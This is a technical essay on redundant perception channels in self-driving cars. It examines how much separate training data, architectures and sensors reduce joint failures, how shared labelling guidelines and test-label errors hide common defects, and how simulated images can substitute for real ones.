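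Adding more data of the same kind improves accuracy less and less. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, increasing the training data from 10% to 30% of the Waymo scenes raised average precision for vehicles by 11.7 points. Going from 50% to 100% raised it by only 3.5 points for vehicles and 2.7 for pedestrians. The content of the extra data matters too. Because San Francisco has many pedestrians, adding its data raised the pedestrian score in Phoenix and Mountain View from 20.6 to 25.7, while adding those two cities' data slightly lowered San Francisco's score.

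For redundancy, the difference is larger than these scores suggest. Suppose two channels each fail on 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs, independently, and both always fail on wheelchair users, who appear in 1 in 10,000 inputs.

| Change to the training data | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 101 |
| A similar dataset halves each channel's ordinary failures | 100 |
| One channel learns to detect half of the wheelchair users | 51 |
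| Both channels do so, and their remaining failures are independent | 26 |

The similar dataset makes each channel look nearly twice as good in an ordinary test but hardly changes how often both fail together. Targeted recordings make joint failures much less frequent but barely affect either channel's average score, so a developer who chooses data by that score would buy the wrong data.

Targeted recording can also be a faster way to obtain rare cases. At the rate found in nuScenes, a developer would need about 20 times as much data, or 110 hours of scenes, to reach the 10,000 wheelchair boxes required for the detection task. Ordinary driving would probably take longer, because the nuScenes team had already selected scenes with rare objects. On a planned drive that keeps one wheelchair user in view, labelling two frames per second yields 7,200 boxes an hour, so the 9,500 boxes nuScenes lacks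 would take less than two hours to record.

However, the 503 boxes could come from as few as 13 people, because someone who stays in view for a whole 20-second nuScenes scene gets about 40 boxes. Recording one volunteer for two hours would produce thousands of nearly identical examples. A useful collection needs many people, wheelchairs, streets and lighting conditions, which makes it more expensive than the recording time suggests.

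A developer can also search existing recordings for difficult cases. Fong and colleagues used a detector to help choose about 75% of the nuImages pictures, favouring images on which it was uncertain and focusing on rare classes, rain, snow and night. They drew the other 25% evenly from the recordings to keep the set representative. This method can find objects that the detector is uncertain about, such as a bicycle in the rain, but it can miss a kneeling driver whom the detector confidently classifies as background. If one detector selects the data for both channels, both datasets will lack the same cases.

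People have to look for such cases elsewhere, in accident reports, complaints from road users, or a list of postures and mobility aids compiled without consulting any existing dataset. They then need a labelling rule that includes what they find.

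## An experiment with networks trained on separate data

Recording large numbers of wheelchair users or kneeling drivers is expensive. A developer with a large pool of recordings can more cheaply split it into disjoint subsets and train each channel on a different one. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how much this reduces the dependence between two networks. They wanted to know whether redundancy could cut the cost of testing self-driving cars, because demonstrating a given level of safety takes far less test data with two networks that fail independently than with a single network.

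### Eight ways to train a pair

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on the letters in EMNIST, which extends the handwritten digits of MNIST. The two networks in a pair either shared or did not share each of three things:

- the training data, which the researchers otherwise split into two disjoint parts
- the architecture, which otherwise had three layers of pattern-detecting filters in one network and two in the other
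- the initialisation, which is the rule for drawing a network's random starting weights

This gives eight combinations, and the researchers trained each one ten times. The table shows five of them, and the other three closely match the rows with the same data setting. The joint failure rates are calculated here from the paper's average accuracies and correlations.

| What the networks did not share | EMNIST: error correlation | EMNIST: accuracy | EMNIST: joint failures | CIFAR-10: error correlation | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: joint failures |
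|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22.3% |
| Initialisation | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.2% | 22.6% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 22.7% |
| Data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26.3% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 25.9% |

Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.71 to 0.58 on EMNIST and from 0.73 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture or the initialisation changed it by at most about 0.01. A statistical test rejected independence in all eight combinations.

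The experiment doesn't show that the choice of method is unimportant, because adding one layer changes the architecture only slightly. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained seven classifiers on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Two were convolutional networks, the type that Gottschalk and colleagues used. Their errors correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other five classifiers, which included a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). However, the researchers didn't tune the classifiers for accuracy, and weak classifiers may differ in ways that good ones would not.

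### Joint failures with separate data

The joint failure rates in the table follow from the definition of error correlation. If two networks each fail with probability p, the covariance of their failures is the joint failure probability minus p². The correlation r is this covariance divided by p(1 − p), so

joint failure probability = p² + r·p(1 − p).

For the EMNIST pair that shared everything, p is 0.0883 and r is 0.71, so the joint failure rate is 0.0078 + 0.0572, or 6.5%. With separate data, p rises to 0.1035 and r falls to 0.58, and the joint rate is again about 6.5%. On CIFAR-10, joint failures rose from about 22% to 26%. Separating the data made the networks' failures less correlated but did not make joint failures less frequent, because each network also failed more often.

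If accuracy had stayed the same, joint failures would have dropped to 5.4% on EMNIST and 20.9% on CIFAR-10. In the three-term formula for shared datasets, most of the dependence would then come from inputs that are hard for a network regardless of which half of the data it is trained on.

The loss of accuracy is hard to explain. According to the paper, every network trained on only half of the data, so that pairs with shared data would not have twice as many examples. On that description, a network's accuracy should not depend on whether its partner learned from the same half. The networks with shared data may have used the full training set after all, or one half may have been harder to learn from than the other. The first explanation would make the comparison less controlled but more realistic, since a developer who splits a fixed pool of data gives each channel fewer examples.

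Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, found a similar trade-off when they trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST's 60,000 training images. In one of their three configurations, the networks recognised 99.42% and 99.56% of the test digits. Adding their outputs together gave 99.57%, while a single network trained on all the images reached 99.58%. The second network therefore did little more than compensate for the halved data, though Doran and Reif saw the result as "a path forward". They did not report how often both networks failed.

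A falling correlation can therefore be misleading, and a developer should also report the joint failure rate. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes a measure based on joint failures for object detectors. The measure is 1 minus the share of objects in each image that every detector gets wrong, averaged over all images and counting both missed objects and false alarms. This is the best reliability that any voting rule could achieve with those detectors, because no vote can recover an object that all of them got wrong.

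### Confident errors and training for independence

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For pairs that shared nothing, the correlation was still 0.99 or higher in the least uncertain group, compared with 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR-10 in the most uncertain group. So when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too. A voter that checks for disagreement or low confidence would miss these errors.

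Wrong test labels could produce the same pattern. If a clear photograph of a cat has the label "dog", both networks may confidently answer "cat", and both answers then count as failures. Some of the measured dependence may therefore come from the test set rather than the networks.

The researchers then tried to remove the dependence during training by adding a penalty to the loss function whenever one network made a mistake and the other leaned towards the same wrong answer. With a moderate penalty, the correlation on EMNIST fell to about 0.5 and the combined accuracy of the pair rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. With an extreme penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from over 91% to about 72%.

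Adding more networks did not solve the problem either. Five ordinary networks trained on the same letters were all wrong on about 4% of the test images. If they had failed independently, all five would have been wrong on about 2 images in a million.

Giving each network a different view worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.24. The researchers rotated three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits by a different angle for each of five networks, then flattened them into pictures. However, the networks were much less accurate, at 70% to 82%, and all five failed together on about 3% of the digits, roughly 30 times as often as independent networks would have. Five views of one digit also only roughly approximate the differences between a camera, a lidar and a radar.

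### Why small correlations matter

An error correlation of 0.01 would count as negligible in most fields. For rare failures, it removes most of the benefit of redundancy. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, and the formula becomes

joint failure probability ≈ r·p + p².

The first term has the same form as the common-cause term in the beta-factor model, with r in place of β. Since the joint failure probability can't fall below about r·p, a second channel can reduce failures by a factor of at most 1/r. With a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 100, however reliable each channel is. The table shows the effect for two channels that each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs.

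| Error correlation | Joint failures per million inputs | Reduction compared with one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2 | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 251 | 4 times |
| 0.58 | 580 | 1.7 times |

Redundancy keeps most of its benefit only if the correlation between the channels' failures is about as small as the probability that one channel fails. The lowest correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between ordinary pairs with separate data was 0.57, several hundred times too high for channels that fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs. But their networks were wrong on at least a tenth of their inputs, and nobody knows whether networks with that much lower failure rate would have a similar correlation.

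### The cost of proving a low correlation

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much data it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. In 2019, people drove at least 250 million kilometres on German roads for each death. On the most favourable assumptions, several of them rough guesses, the test would need 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. Two independent channels would reduce the number of images to 52 million, because each channel would only have to meet a much weaker target. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels would raise the number to 37 billion.

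The smaller figure is valid only if the developer knows the channels are independent, and showing independence also takes data. Suppose a system is allowed to fail on at most 1 in a million inputs.

1. To prove this directly with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3 million test inputs without a single failure.
2. If the two channels are independent, each only has to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. About 3,700 inputs per channel without a failure are enough.
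3. To justify the second method, the developer must show that the correlation is no higher than about 0.001. Even if the true correlation is zero, the measured value varies by about 1/√N, where N is the number of test inputs. Bringing the upper 95% limit down to 0.001 takes (1.645/0.001)² inputs, or about 2.7 million.

The third step requires nearly as much data as the second step saved. Gottschalk and colleagues derived this result in general form, using a standard approximation for the uncertainty of a correlation. It holds because evidence about dependence comes mainly from joint failures, the same rare events that a direct test of the system has to look for.

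Showing that two channels are dependent takes far fewer test inputs than showing that they are independent. If the same two channels had a correlation of 0.5, a test of 10,000 inputs would produce about five joint failures, compared with 0.01 expected under independence. A developer can therefore rule out strong dependence with a test of this size, but has to support a claim of very weak dependence with other evidence, such as an analysis of what the channels share.

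### Larger and newer experiments

The networks in this experiment had only two or three filter layers, so the result needs checking on larger ones. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) describes pairs of 18-layer networks in which the two networks were trained on non-overlapping parts of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The networks in a pair agreed with each other about as often as each was correct. This was roughly true for both accurate and inaccurate networks, and for several other types of classifier.

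This sets a lower limit on joint failures. Let J be the probability that both networks are wrong. They are both right with probability 1 − 2p + J and give the same wrong answer with probability at most J, so they agree with probability at most 1 − 2p + 2J. If agreement equals the accuracy, 1 − p, then J must be at least p/2, so at least half of each network's errors are shared. For networks that are wrong 10% of the time, the error correlation is then at least 0.44. The EMNIST and CIFAR-10 pairs trained on separate data share about 62% and 78% of their errors, above the minimum of half.

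In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) directly compared shared and disjoint training data. They trained models on credit contract records and US census data to predict different facts about the same person, such as whether the person has a job and whether they have health insurance. They divided the rate at which all models failed on the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. This ratio was generally higher with shared data, although in several cases it was similar or lower. Unlike in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment, error rates in the two settings were nearly identical, which suggests that separating data doesn't have to reduce accuracy when each model gets the same number of examples.

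The two settings became more alike as the datasets grew. If this also applies to driving data, partitioning the data helps least when a developer has a large pool of it. Experiments on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, suggest a similar effect. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), networks trained on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs generated nearly identical faces from the same starting noise once the sets were large enough. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports the same result for two sets of 100,000 photographs, but the networks differed when there was little noise left to remove. According to *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), other researchers have found this similarity even between networks with different architectures,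 and have traced part of it to statistics that the two halves of a dataset share. None of the diffusion experiments counted failures, so they support the result only indirectly.

The labels may matter as well as the images. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that two networks generally developed more similar internal representations when they shared more training examples. They then gave both networks identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits but varied the labels, so that one network might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name everything. The more the labelling tasks overlapped, the more similar the networks became. This offers some support for separate labelling rules, although naming a shape and naming a digit differ far more than two definitions of a pedestrian,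 and similar representations don't necessarily mean shared errors.

Training networks on data from different sources seems to help more than training them on different parts of one dataset. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models on ImageNet, mostly of similar accuracy. Pairs that differed only in their starting weights shared the most errors, followed by pairs that differed in training settings, then architecture, then training objective. Pairs trained on different large datasets shared the fewest. Combining a standard network with 76.5% accuracy and a model trained on a separately collected set of images, with 75.5%, gave 83.4%. However, the models with the least similar errors tended to differ in both dataset and training objective, so the gain isn't due to the data alone. The paper also cites earlier work in which groups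 of networks trained on subsets of one dataset were no more accurate than a single network trained on all of it.

The best recent figures for real sensors come from *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026), which tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes. Of these objects, 31.2% were missed by both detectors, compared with the 21.3% expected if their failures had been independent. This corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.40. The correlation was 0.16 for objects within 10 metres and 0.51 for those beyond 50 metres. Distance makes objects harder for both sensors to detect, so it accounts for part of the overall correlation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes another shared weakness, in which radar and lidar software both sometimes fail to distinguish stationary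 objects from the background.

Cao and colleagues used ready-made detectors and did not vary the training data, so their correlation can't show the effect of separate data. No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to repeat the eight combinations with driving detectors. In the available studies, separate data usually reduces dependence, but a large part of it remains. The evidence on how much remains comes from small images and tables of personal data.

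### What a partition leaves shared

Partitions of one pool still share the same fleet, annotation guideline and operational design domain. They also share annotators unless the developer assigns separate teams. Some recordings may be nearly identical across partitions, because frames from one drive can end up in different partitions.

An experiment in *Distributional Generalization* helps show why a shared guideline matters. The researchers mislabelled a fraction of the images in one CIFAR-10 class and trained a network until it reproduced all its training labels. On new images of that class, the network made the same mistake at about the same rate. Preliminary tests suggested that this also roughly holds for a single image, so a network trained on a fresh dataset would mislabel a given image of that class with about the same probability.

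If annotators forget to label 30% of kneeling people at random, two networks trained in this way on separate data would each miss about 30% of them, and both would miss the same 9% or so. If a guideline excludes all kneeling people, every kneeling person is labelled wrongly in each partition, and both networks miss all of them.

### Splitting by drive, place and time

Leakage occurs when nearly identical examples end up in different partitions, which is likely with video. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that consecutive images are strongly related while a car has moved less than a metre, and only weakly related after 10 metres. At 50 km/h and 20 images per second, a car records about 14 images in 10 metres. If software assigns each image to one of two partitions at random, the chance that all 14 go to the same partition is 1 in 8,192, so almost every 10-metre stretch of road appears in both.

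Leakage can turn a random labelling mistake into an error that both networks share. If an annotator overlooks a kneeling driver in every image taken as the car approaches, about half of those images go into each channel's training set. Both networks can then memorise the same missing box, even though no image is in both sets.

Splitting data by drive prevents the most obvious leakage, because all images from one recording stay together. Cao and colleagues similarly kept all the objects in a scene in the same part of the data for a model that predicts which detectors will find an object. But a scene in nuScenes lasts only 20 seconds, and two scenes can come from the same drive, so a developer should keep whole drives together and not just individual scenes.

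Separate drives can still record the same shop windows, road signs and parked vans if a test car uses the same street every morning. To split the data by place, the developer divides the map into areas and gives all recordings from one area to one channel, leaving out a strip along the boundary so that the same building isn't visible from both sides.

Recordings from different places can be linked if they were made at the same time. Two cars in different districts on the same rainy afternoon record the same weather and light, and the same annotators may label both recordings that week under the same temporary instruction. Assigning whole days or weeks to one channel reduces this link. If the data is also split by place, recordings from one channel's area on the other channel's days belong to neither channel and have to be discarded. With two areas and two equal periods, about half of the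 pool is lost.

Strict splits can also harm the channels. If one channel learns only from the city centre and the other only from the suburbs, each may do badly in the other's area, leaving only one reliable channel in each place. The developer can limit this by using many small areas and putting some of every type in each partition. However, this creates more boundaries, so more recordings are discarded. It is still worthwhile to search for near-duplicate images across the partitions.

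No published experiment appears to measure how much leakage between partitions increases joint failures. A developer could measure this by training two pairs of networks on equal amounts of data, dividing the images between the networks at random for one pair and by drive for the other. The developer could then compare how often the two networks in each pair fail together on drives that neither pair was trained on.

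### Comparison with ISO/IEC TR 5469

The results conflict with the statement in ISO/IEC TR 5469 that independently trained models are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. When one network in a pair that shared no data, architecture or initialisation failed on an EMNIST letter, the other also failed about 62% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the figure was about 77%. If the failures had been independent, the figures would have been about 10% and 34%.

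Defenders of the technical report could object that two halves of one benchmark are only weakly independent. The networks in each pair differed narrowly in training data and slightly in AI technology, two of the eight forms of diversity in clause 10.2.4. They had the same labels, the same kind of image and the same development team. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that channels with separate labelling rules and different sensors would fail together much less often.

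*NV-DNN*, the paper cited in the clause, found that independent training data did the most to reduce shared faults. The experiment only partly supports this. Separate data also had the largest effect on error correlation in Gottschalk and colleagues' pairs, but it did not make joint failures less frequent. The clause sets no minimum for how different the data must be, so a developer could split one pool in half and list "different training data" in the safety argument. On EMNIST, splitting the data this way left joint failures at about 6.5%.

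## A traffic-sign safety case and shared test labels

Test labels that repeat a mistake from the training labels can hide a defect that two channels share. A worked example from the standards body BSI shows how this could happen even when a developer keeps testing and development separate.

### The stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of a network that finds traffic signs in camera images for a self-driving vehicle on UK roads. The vehicle processes information in several parallel channels, but the example covers only this network. The network must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, and locate the sign to within 1.2 metres. Hawkins converts these requirements and a limit on false alarms into one target, a mean average precision of at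 least 0.90. The network must meet this target in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

The data consists of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Five requirements apply to it.

| Data requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| The images represent what the vehicle's own camera will record | The cameras differ, but they perform similarly and have the same resolution |
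| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The developer removes images with irrelevant German signs |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers receive training, and someone checks a random sample of boxes |
| Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | The developer merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed-limit signs |
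| The samples cover every viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Software adds rain, fog and glare to make up for missing images |

The developer creates three datasets. The development data is used to train the network. The internal test data, which is 20% of the images in each class, is used to choose among many candidate networks. The verification data is used for the final test and must be created by people who take no part in development. They add images of especially difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where they can't find real images, they alter existing ones.

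This separation helps because the testers have no reason to favour a particular network and may think of difficult cases that the developers overlooked. But the example mentions no separate recordings for verification, so both groups apparently work from the same German images. A road layout or type of sign that the original cameras never recorded would be missing from all three datasets. The rule about boxes also applies to all three. When testers add fog to an existing image, the new image normally keeps the old labels.

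Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that a real developer would repeat many times, so later passes could correct some of these weaknesses.

### Dataset requirements in ISO/PAS 8800

The example follows clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). According to Hawkins, the clause requires a developer to define a lifecycle for its datasets, from gathering the data to maintaining it after the vehicle is on the road. The developer must identify the properties that make a dataset safe to use, analyse how the data could fall short, and find the root causes. It must then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate these shortcomings, and link each requirement to a safety requirement for the AI system.

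*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine of the specification's dataset properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence here means that information does not leak between datasets, for example through consecutive video frames or recordings of the same streets in the same weather.

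Two datasets can satisfy this definition and still share a labelling rule. If the rule is wrong, the error comes under accuracy or correctness instead, and an analyst may check those for each dataset separately without noticing that both contain the same mistake. Some checks don't examine whether labels are right. One of Abbaspour and colleagues' examples requires a dataset to contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 images annotated under a wrong rule would pass.

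The specification allows developers to do better by treating a guideline shared by the training and verification data as a dataset shortcoming, and requiring a separate guideline as the countermeasure.

### One labelling rule from training to verification

Suppose the guideline for the stop-sign detector requires annotators to label only permanent signs. They then don't label stop signs that road workers have put on portable stands.

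1. In training, the network sees these signs without boxes and tends to learn that they are background.
2. Some candidate networks detect them anyway, because they look much like other stop signs. The internal test counts each of these detections as a false alarm.
3. The developer chooses the candidate with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. This favours networks that ignore the stands.
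4. The outside testers label the verification images under the same guideline and leave out the same signs. The chosen network ignores them too, so the test scores it as correct.

Checking a random sample of boxes, as the example does, would not reveal the problem, since there is no box to check.

Altered images can expose some labelling mistakes, though. If the guideline excluded signs covered by leaves, testers could use software to add leaves to an image of a clearly visible, labelled sign. The sign's bounding box would stay in place, and a network that had learned to ignore covered signs would fail the test. The same method does not help with portable stands unless someone thinks of adding them to the images.

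Correct labels might not be enough either. The requirement allows the detector to miss signs in 5% of frames, so it could ignore every sign on a stand and still pass if such signs appear in fewer than 5% of the relevant frames. The developer would need a separate requirement for temporary signs.

### Scores under wrong test labels

When a network only has to decide whether a scene contains a stop sign, a wrong test label also causes correct answers to be counted as errors. If both channels detect an unlabelled stop sign, the test records a joint failure.

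Suppose a test has 10,000 scenes, and 100 of them contain an unlabelled stop sign on a stand. Four networks each fail on 99 (1%) of the other 9,900 scenes, independently of one another. Networks A and B ignore every sign on a stand, while C and D detect them all.

| Pair of channels | Measured failures of each | True failures of each | Measured joint failures | True joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
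| A and B | 99 and 99 | 199 and 199 | 1 | 101 |
| A and C | 99 and 199 | 199 and 99 | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 199 and 199 | 99 and 99 | 101 | 1 |

A developer who chooses networks by their scores would pick A and B, the pair that fails together most often. Comparing measured joint failures wouldn't help, because A and B appear to fail together as rarely as A and C do. The true error correlation between A and B is 0.50, but the measured one is close to zero. C and D, the two most accurate networks, appear to share a serious defect.

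A larger test would produce the same wrong result with less statistical uncertainty. With 100,000 scenes, about 1,000 would contain an unlabelled sign, and A and B would still look better than C and D. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, make the general point that a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error.

The test is less likely to favour the wrong network when the labelling error is rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 scenes contain a sign on a stand, C's measured disadvantage is 10 failures, while chance alone typically separates two such networks by about 14. C would still score worse than A about three times in four. With dozens of candidates, the network with the best score would probably be one that ignores signs on stands, unless most of the candidates detect them.

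### Audits of test labels

The best-known audit of test labels, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Five crowdworkers then judged each flagged example selected for checking. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The figure for ImageNet was 5.8%, but experts who also reviewed images that the method had not flagged put it closer to 20%. Many of the extra errors were in images that showed objects from more than one class.

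Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models essentially unchanged, but the ranking changed greatly on the mislabelled images for which reviewers had agreed on a new label. On those images, NASNet-large, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the systematic patterns in wrong labels, much as networks A and B do in the example above.

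The way the researchers chose these images may partly explain the reversal. The proposed new labels came from another network, ResNet-50, and an image counted only if most reviewers agreed with the proposed label. This could favour networks similar in design to ResNet-50, which itself rose to second place. The stable overall ranking is unsurprising, because these images made up only 2.9% of the remaining test set. If their share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the whole test.

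Later audits found errors in driving data too, though the numbers depend heavily on what counts as an error. Four of them examined KITTI:

- *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports that 18% of pedestrians had a missing or badly placed box under strict criteria. With very small or uncertain figures and the regions KITTI marks to be ignored, the share was 49%.
- Penquitt and colleagues had experts review 600 images for missing objects of all classes. The original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects, again including those in ignored regions.
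- Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues corrected 97 images with 566 boxes. They added 430 boxes, nearly all for cars that were distant, mostly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image, and removed 41.
- *AutoVDC* (2025), which describes a data-cleaning method based on vision-language models, reports only 39 wrong annotations in its test images. The three types of error it describes all concern existing boxes, such as a van labelled as a car, and not missing ones.

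After relabelling, model rankings were largely stable on COCO, but on KITTI the detector Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first of six, overtaking the three trained on KITTI's original labels. Penquitt and colleagues nonetheless describe the rankings as largely stable. A developer who picked the top two detectors by their original KITTI scores would have had two channels trained on the same incomplete labels, and would have rejected the detector that did best on the fuller labels. KITTI's ignored regions account for part of the change.

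Boxes can also be systematically misplaced. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, and a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found that annotators had apparently fitted boxes to lidar points without allowing for when the sensor recorded them. In a dataset of truck recordings, a private dataset and Argoverse 2, boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the vehicle's true position at the labelled time. Correcting them changed benchmark scores by more than a new method typically improves on its predecessor. Before the correction, a detector that placed a fast car accurately could score lower than one that had learned the annotators' error.

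### Relabelling under a separate guideline

A second guideline reveals the missing stop signs only if it treats temporary signs differently from the first. Its author should therefore start from the safety requirement, which covers any stop sign on the vehicle's path, including temporary ones.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* concludes that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. The paper compares several ways of checking pedestrian boxes. In the cheapest, 11 people answered a single question, whether the object was a pedestrian, and this introduced several hundred new errors. The most careful method collected an average of 48 answers per box and took nearly four minutes of annotators' time for each box, including drawing it. Even Penquitt and colleagues' new KITTI labels missed 11.6% of visible objects.

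A developer can save money by first reviewing the scenes counted as a network's failures. In the example above, 100 of C's 199 measured failures are correct detections of signs on stands, so a reviewer would soon notice the pattern. This works only if the developer reviews the failures before discarding C and the reviewer is free to question the guideline.

If every candidate ignores the stands, there are no such detections to review. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) describes a test for dependence that doesn't require correct labels. It checks whether calculations based on different groups of three classifiers give consistent results. But four networks that all ignore the same signs agree perfectly on those scenes, so nobody can tell from their answers alone that anything is wrong.

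### Reference measurements from another sensor

Instruments can replace human judgement for some labels. For *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors*, Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch (2026) fitted seven vehicles with satellite-navigation and motion sensors accurate to about 1 centimetre under ideal conditions, and made a detailed 3D scan of each vehicle. Software can combine the sensor readings with the scans to calculate where every part of a vehicle was at any moment, so the labels don't depend on how annotators draw boxes or when the lidar recorded a point.

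This method would have avoided the timing errors in Argoverse 2, but it covers only vehicles that carry the equipment, and nobody can equip every pedestrian or stop sign in a city. Berthold and colleagues recorded their data on a test track and a large paved area, and three of the cars had an added roof rack that ordinary cars lack.

A drone gives another independent view. *trajdata* (2023), which brings several datasets of road users' movements into one format, notes that neither its creators nor the original annotators had access to the real-world truth, so it counts implausible events, such as overlapping vehicles and cars that leave the road. A dataset recorded by drone had far fewer such events than datasets recorded from cars. These checks find misplaced boxes but can't find an object that has no box, unless the missing box makes something else look implausible.

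For the stop-sign detector, a developer could find permanent signs that the annotators overlooked by comparing the labels with a highway authority's register of signs. But the register might omit temporary signs, just as the guideline does. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) warns that reference data is itself uncertain and can lack some aspects of the environment.

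### Field outcomes as a reference

Events on the road can expose errors shared by all the datasets. Clause 14.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers collecting data from vehicles in use, and Abbaspour and colleagues describe a common loop in which developers send wrong predictions from the field back to annotators, then retrain the network. But annotators who still follow the old guideline will return the image of the portable stop sign without a box.

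If a safety driver brakes for a stop sign that the car ignored, the developer should therefore treat that event itself as evidence, because the driver's judgement doesn't depend on the guideline. Suppose 1% of stop signs are on stands and both channels ignore those signs. A supervised fleet that passes 10,000 stop signs would produce about 100 of these interventions, enough to reveal the pattern.

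Rare defects take much longer to appear, and without a safety driver, the first evidence of one could be a crash. The review of perception testing cites a proposed target of 10 million hours between safety-critical perception failures. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would average one failure every 1,000 days.

Redundancy also hides defects in a single channel. If A fails to detect a stop sign and C detects it, the car stops normally and the driver has no reason to intervene. To find such defects, the developer would have to record every disagreement between the channels and have someone check the original images without assuming that the annotation guideline is right.

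## Simulated and generated training data

Recording a rare scene can take a fleet years, but a developer can instead create one with a simulator or a generative model. In a simulator, the developer places 3D models of streets, vehicles and people and scripts their movements, and software calculates what a camera or lidar would record. The labels come from the script, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. A generative model learns from recordings and produces new images or video that resemble them, guided by text, a layout of boxes or an edited picture. Anything missing from the recordings tends to be missing from the model's output too.

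Networks trained on synthetic data usually do worse on real roads. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes this synthetic-to-real gap to differences in weather, sensors, backgrounds, scene composition and the appearance of objects.

### An experiment with real, simulated and mixed images

In *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training* (2022), Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever measured how many real images can be replaced with simulated ones. All three worked at dSPACE, which sells simulation software. They took 2,727 real training images from Cityscapes and 25,000 rendered street scenes from Synscapes, a dataset with similar labels and camera positions. They trained the detector YOLOv3 on sets of ten different sizes, with 0% to 100% real images, and repeated each training run five times. They tested it on 500 real images.

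Detectors trained only on simulated images did much worse than those trained on the same number of real images, but detectors trained on a mixture did well. The table shows how many real images each mixture needed to match a detector trained on all 2,727 real images.

| Real share of the mixture | Real images needed, all classes | Real images needed, cars | Real images needed, people |
|---|---|---|---|
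| 5% | 908 | 1,744 | 538 |
| 10% | 778 | 1,844 | 778 |
| 20% | 1,137 | 2,337 | 1,122 |
| 50% | 1,214 | 2,337 | 1,607 |

In the best case, training on 778 real images and about 7,000 simulated ones worked as well as training on 2,727 real ones, reducing the number of real images needed by about 70%. Simulation helped most with people, who are the most common class in Synscapes but much rarer than cars in Cityscapes. The numbers come from curves fitted to the results, and the figure of 1,744 for cars is an extrapolation, because that mixture would need about 33,000 simulated images.

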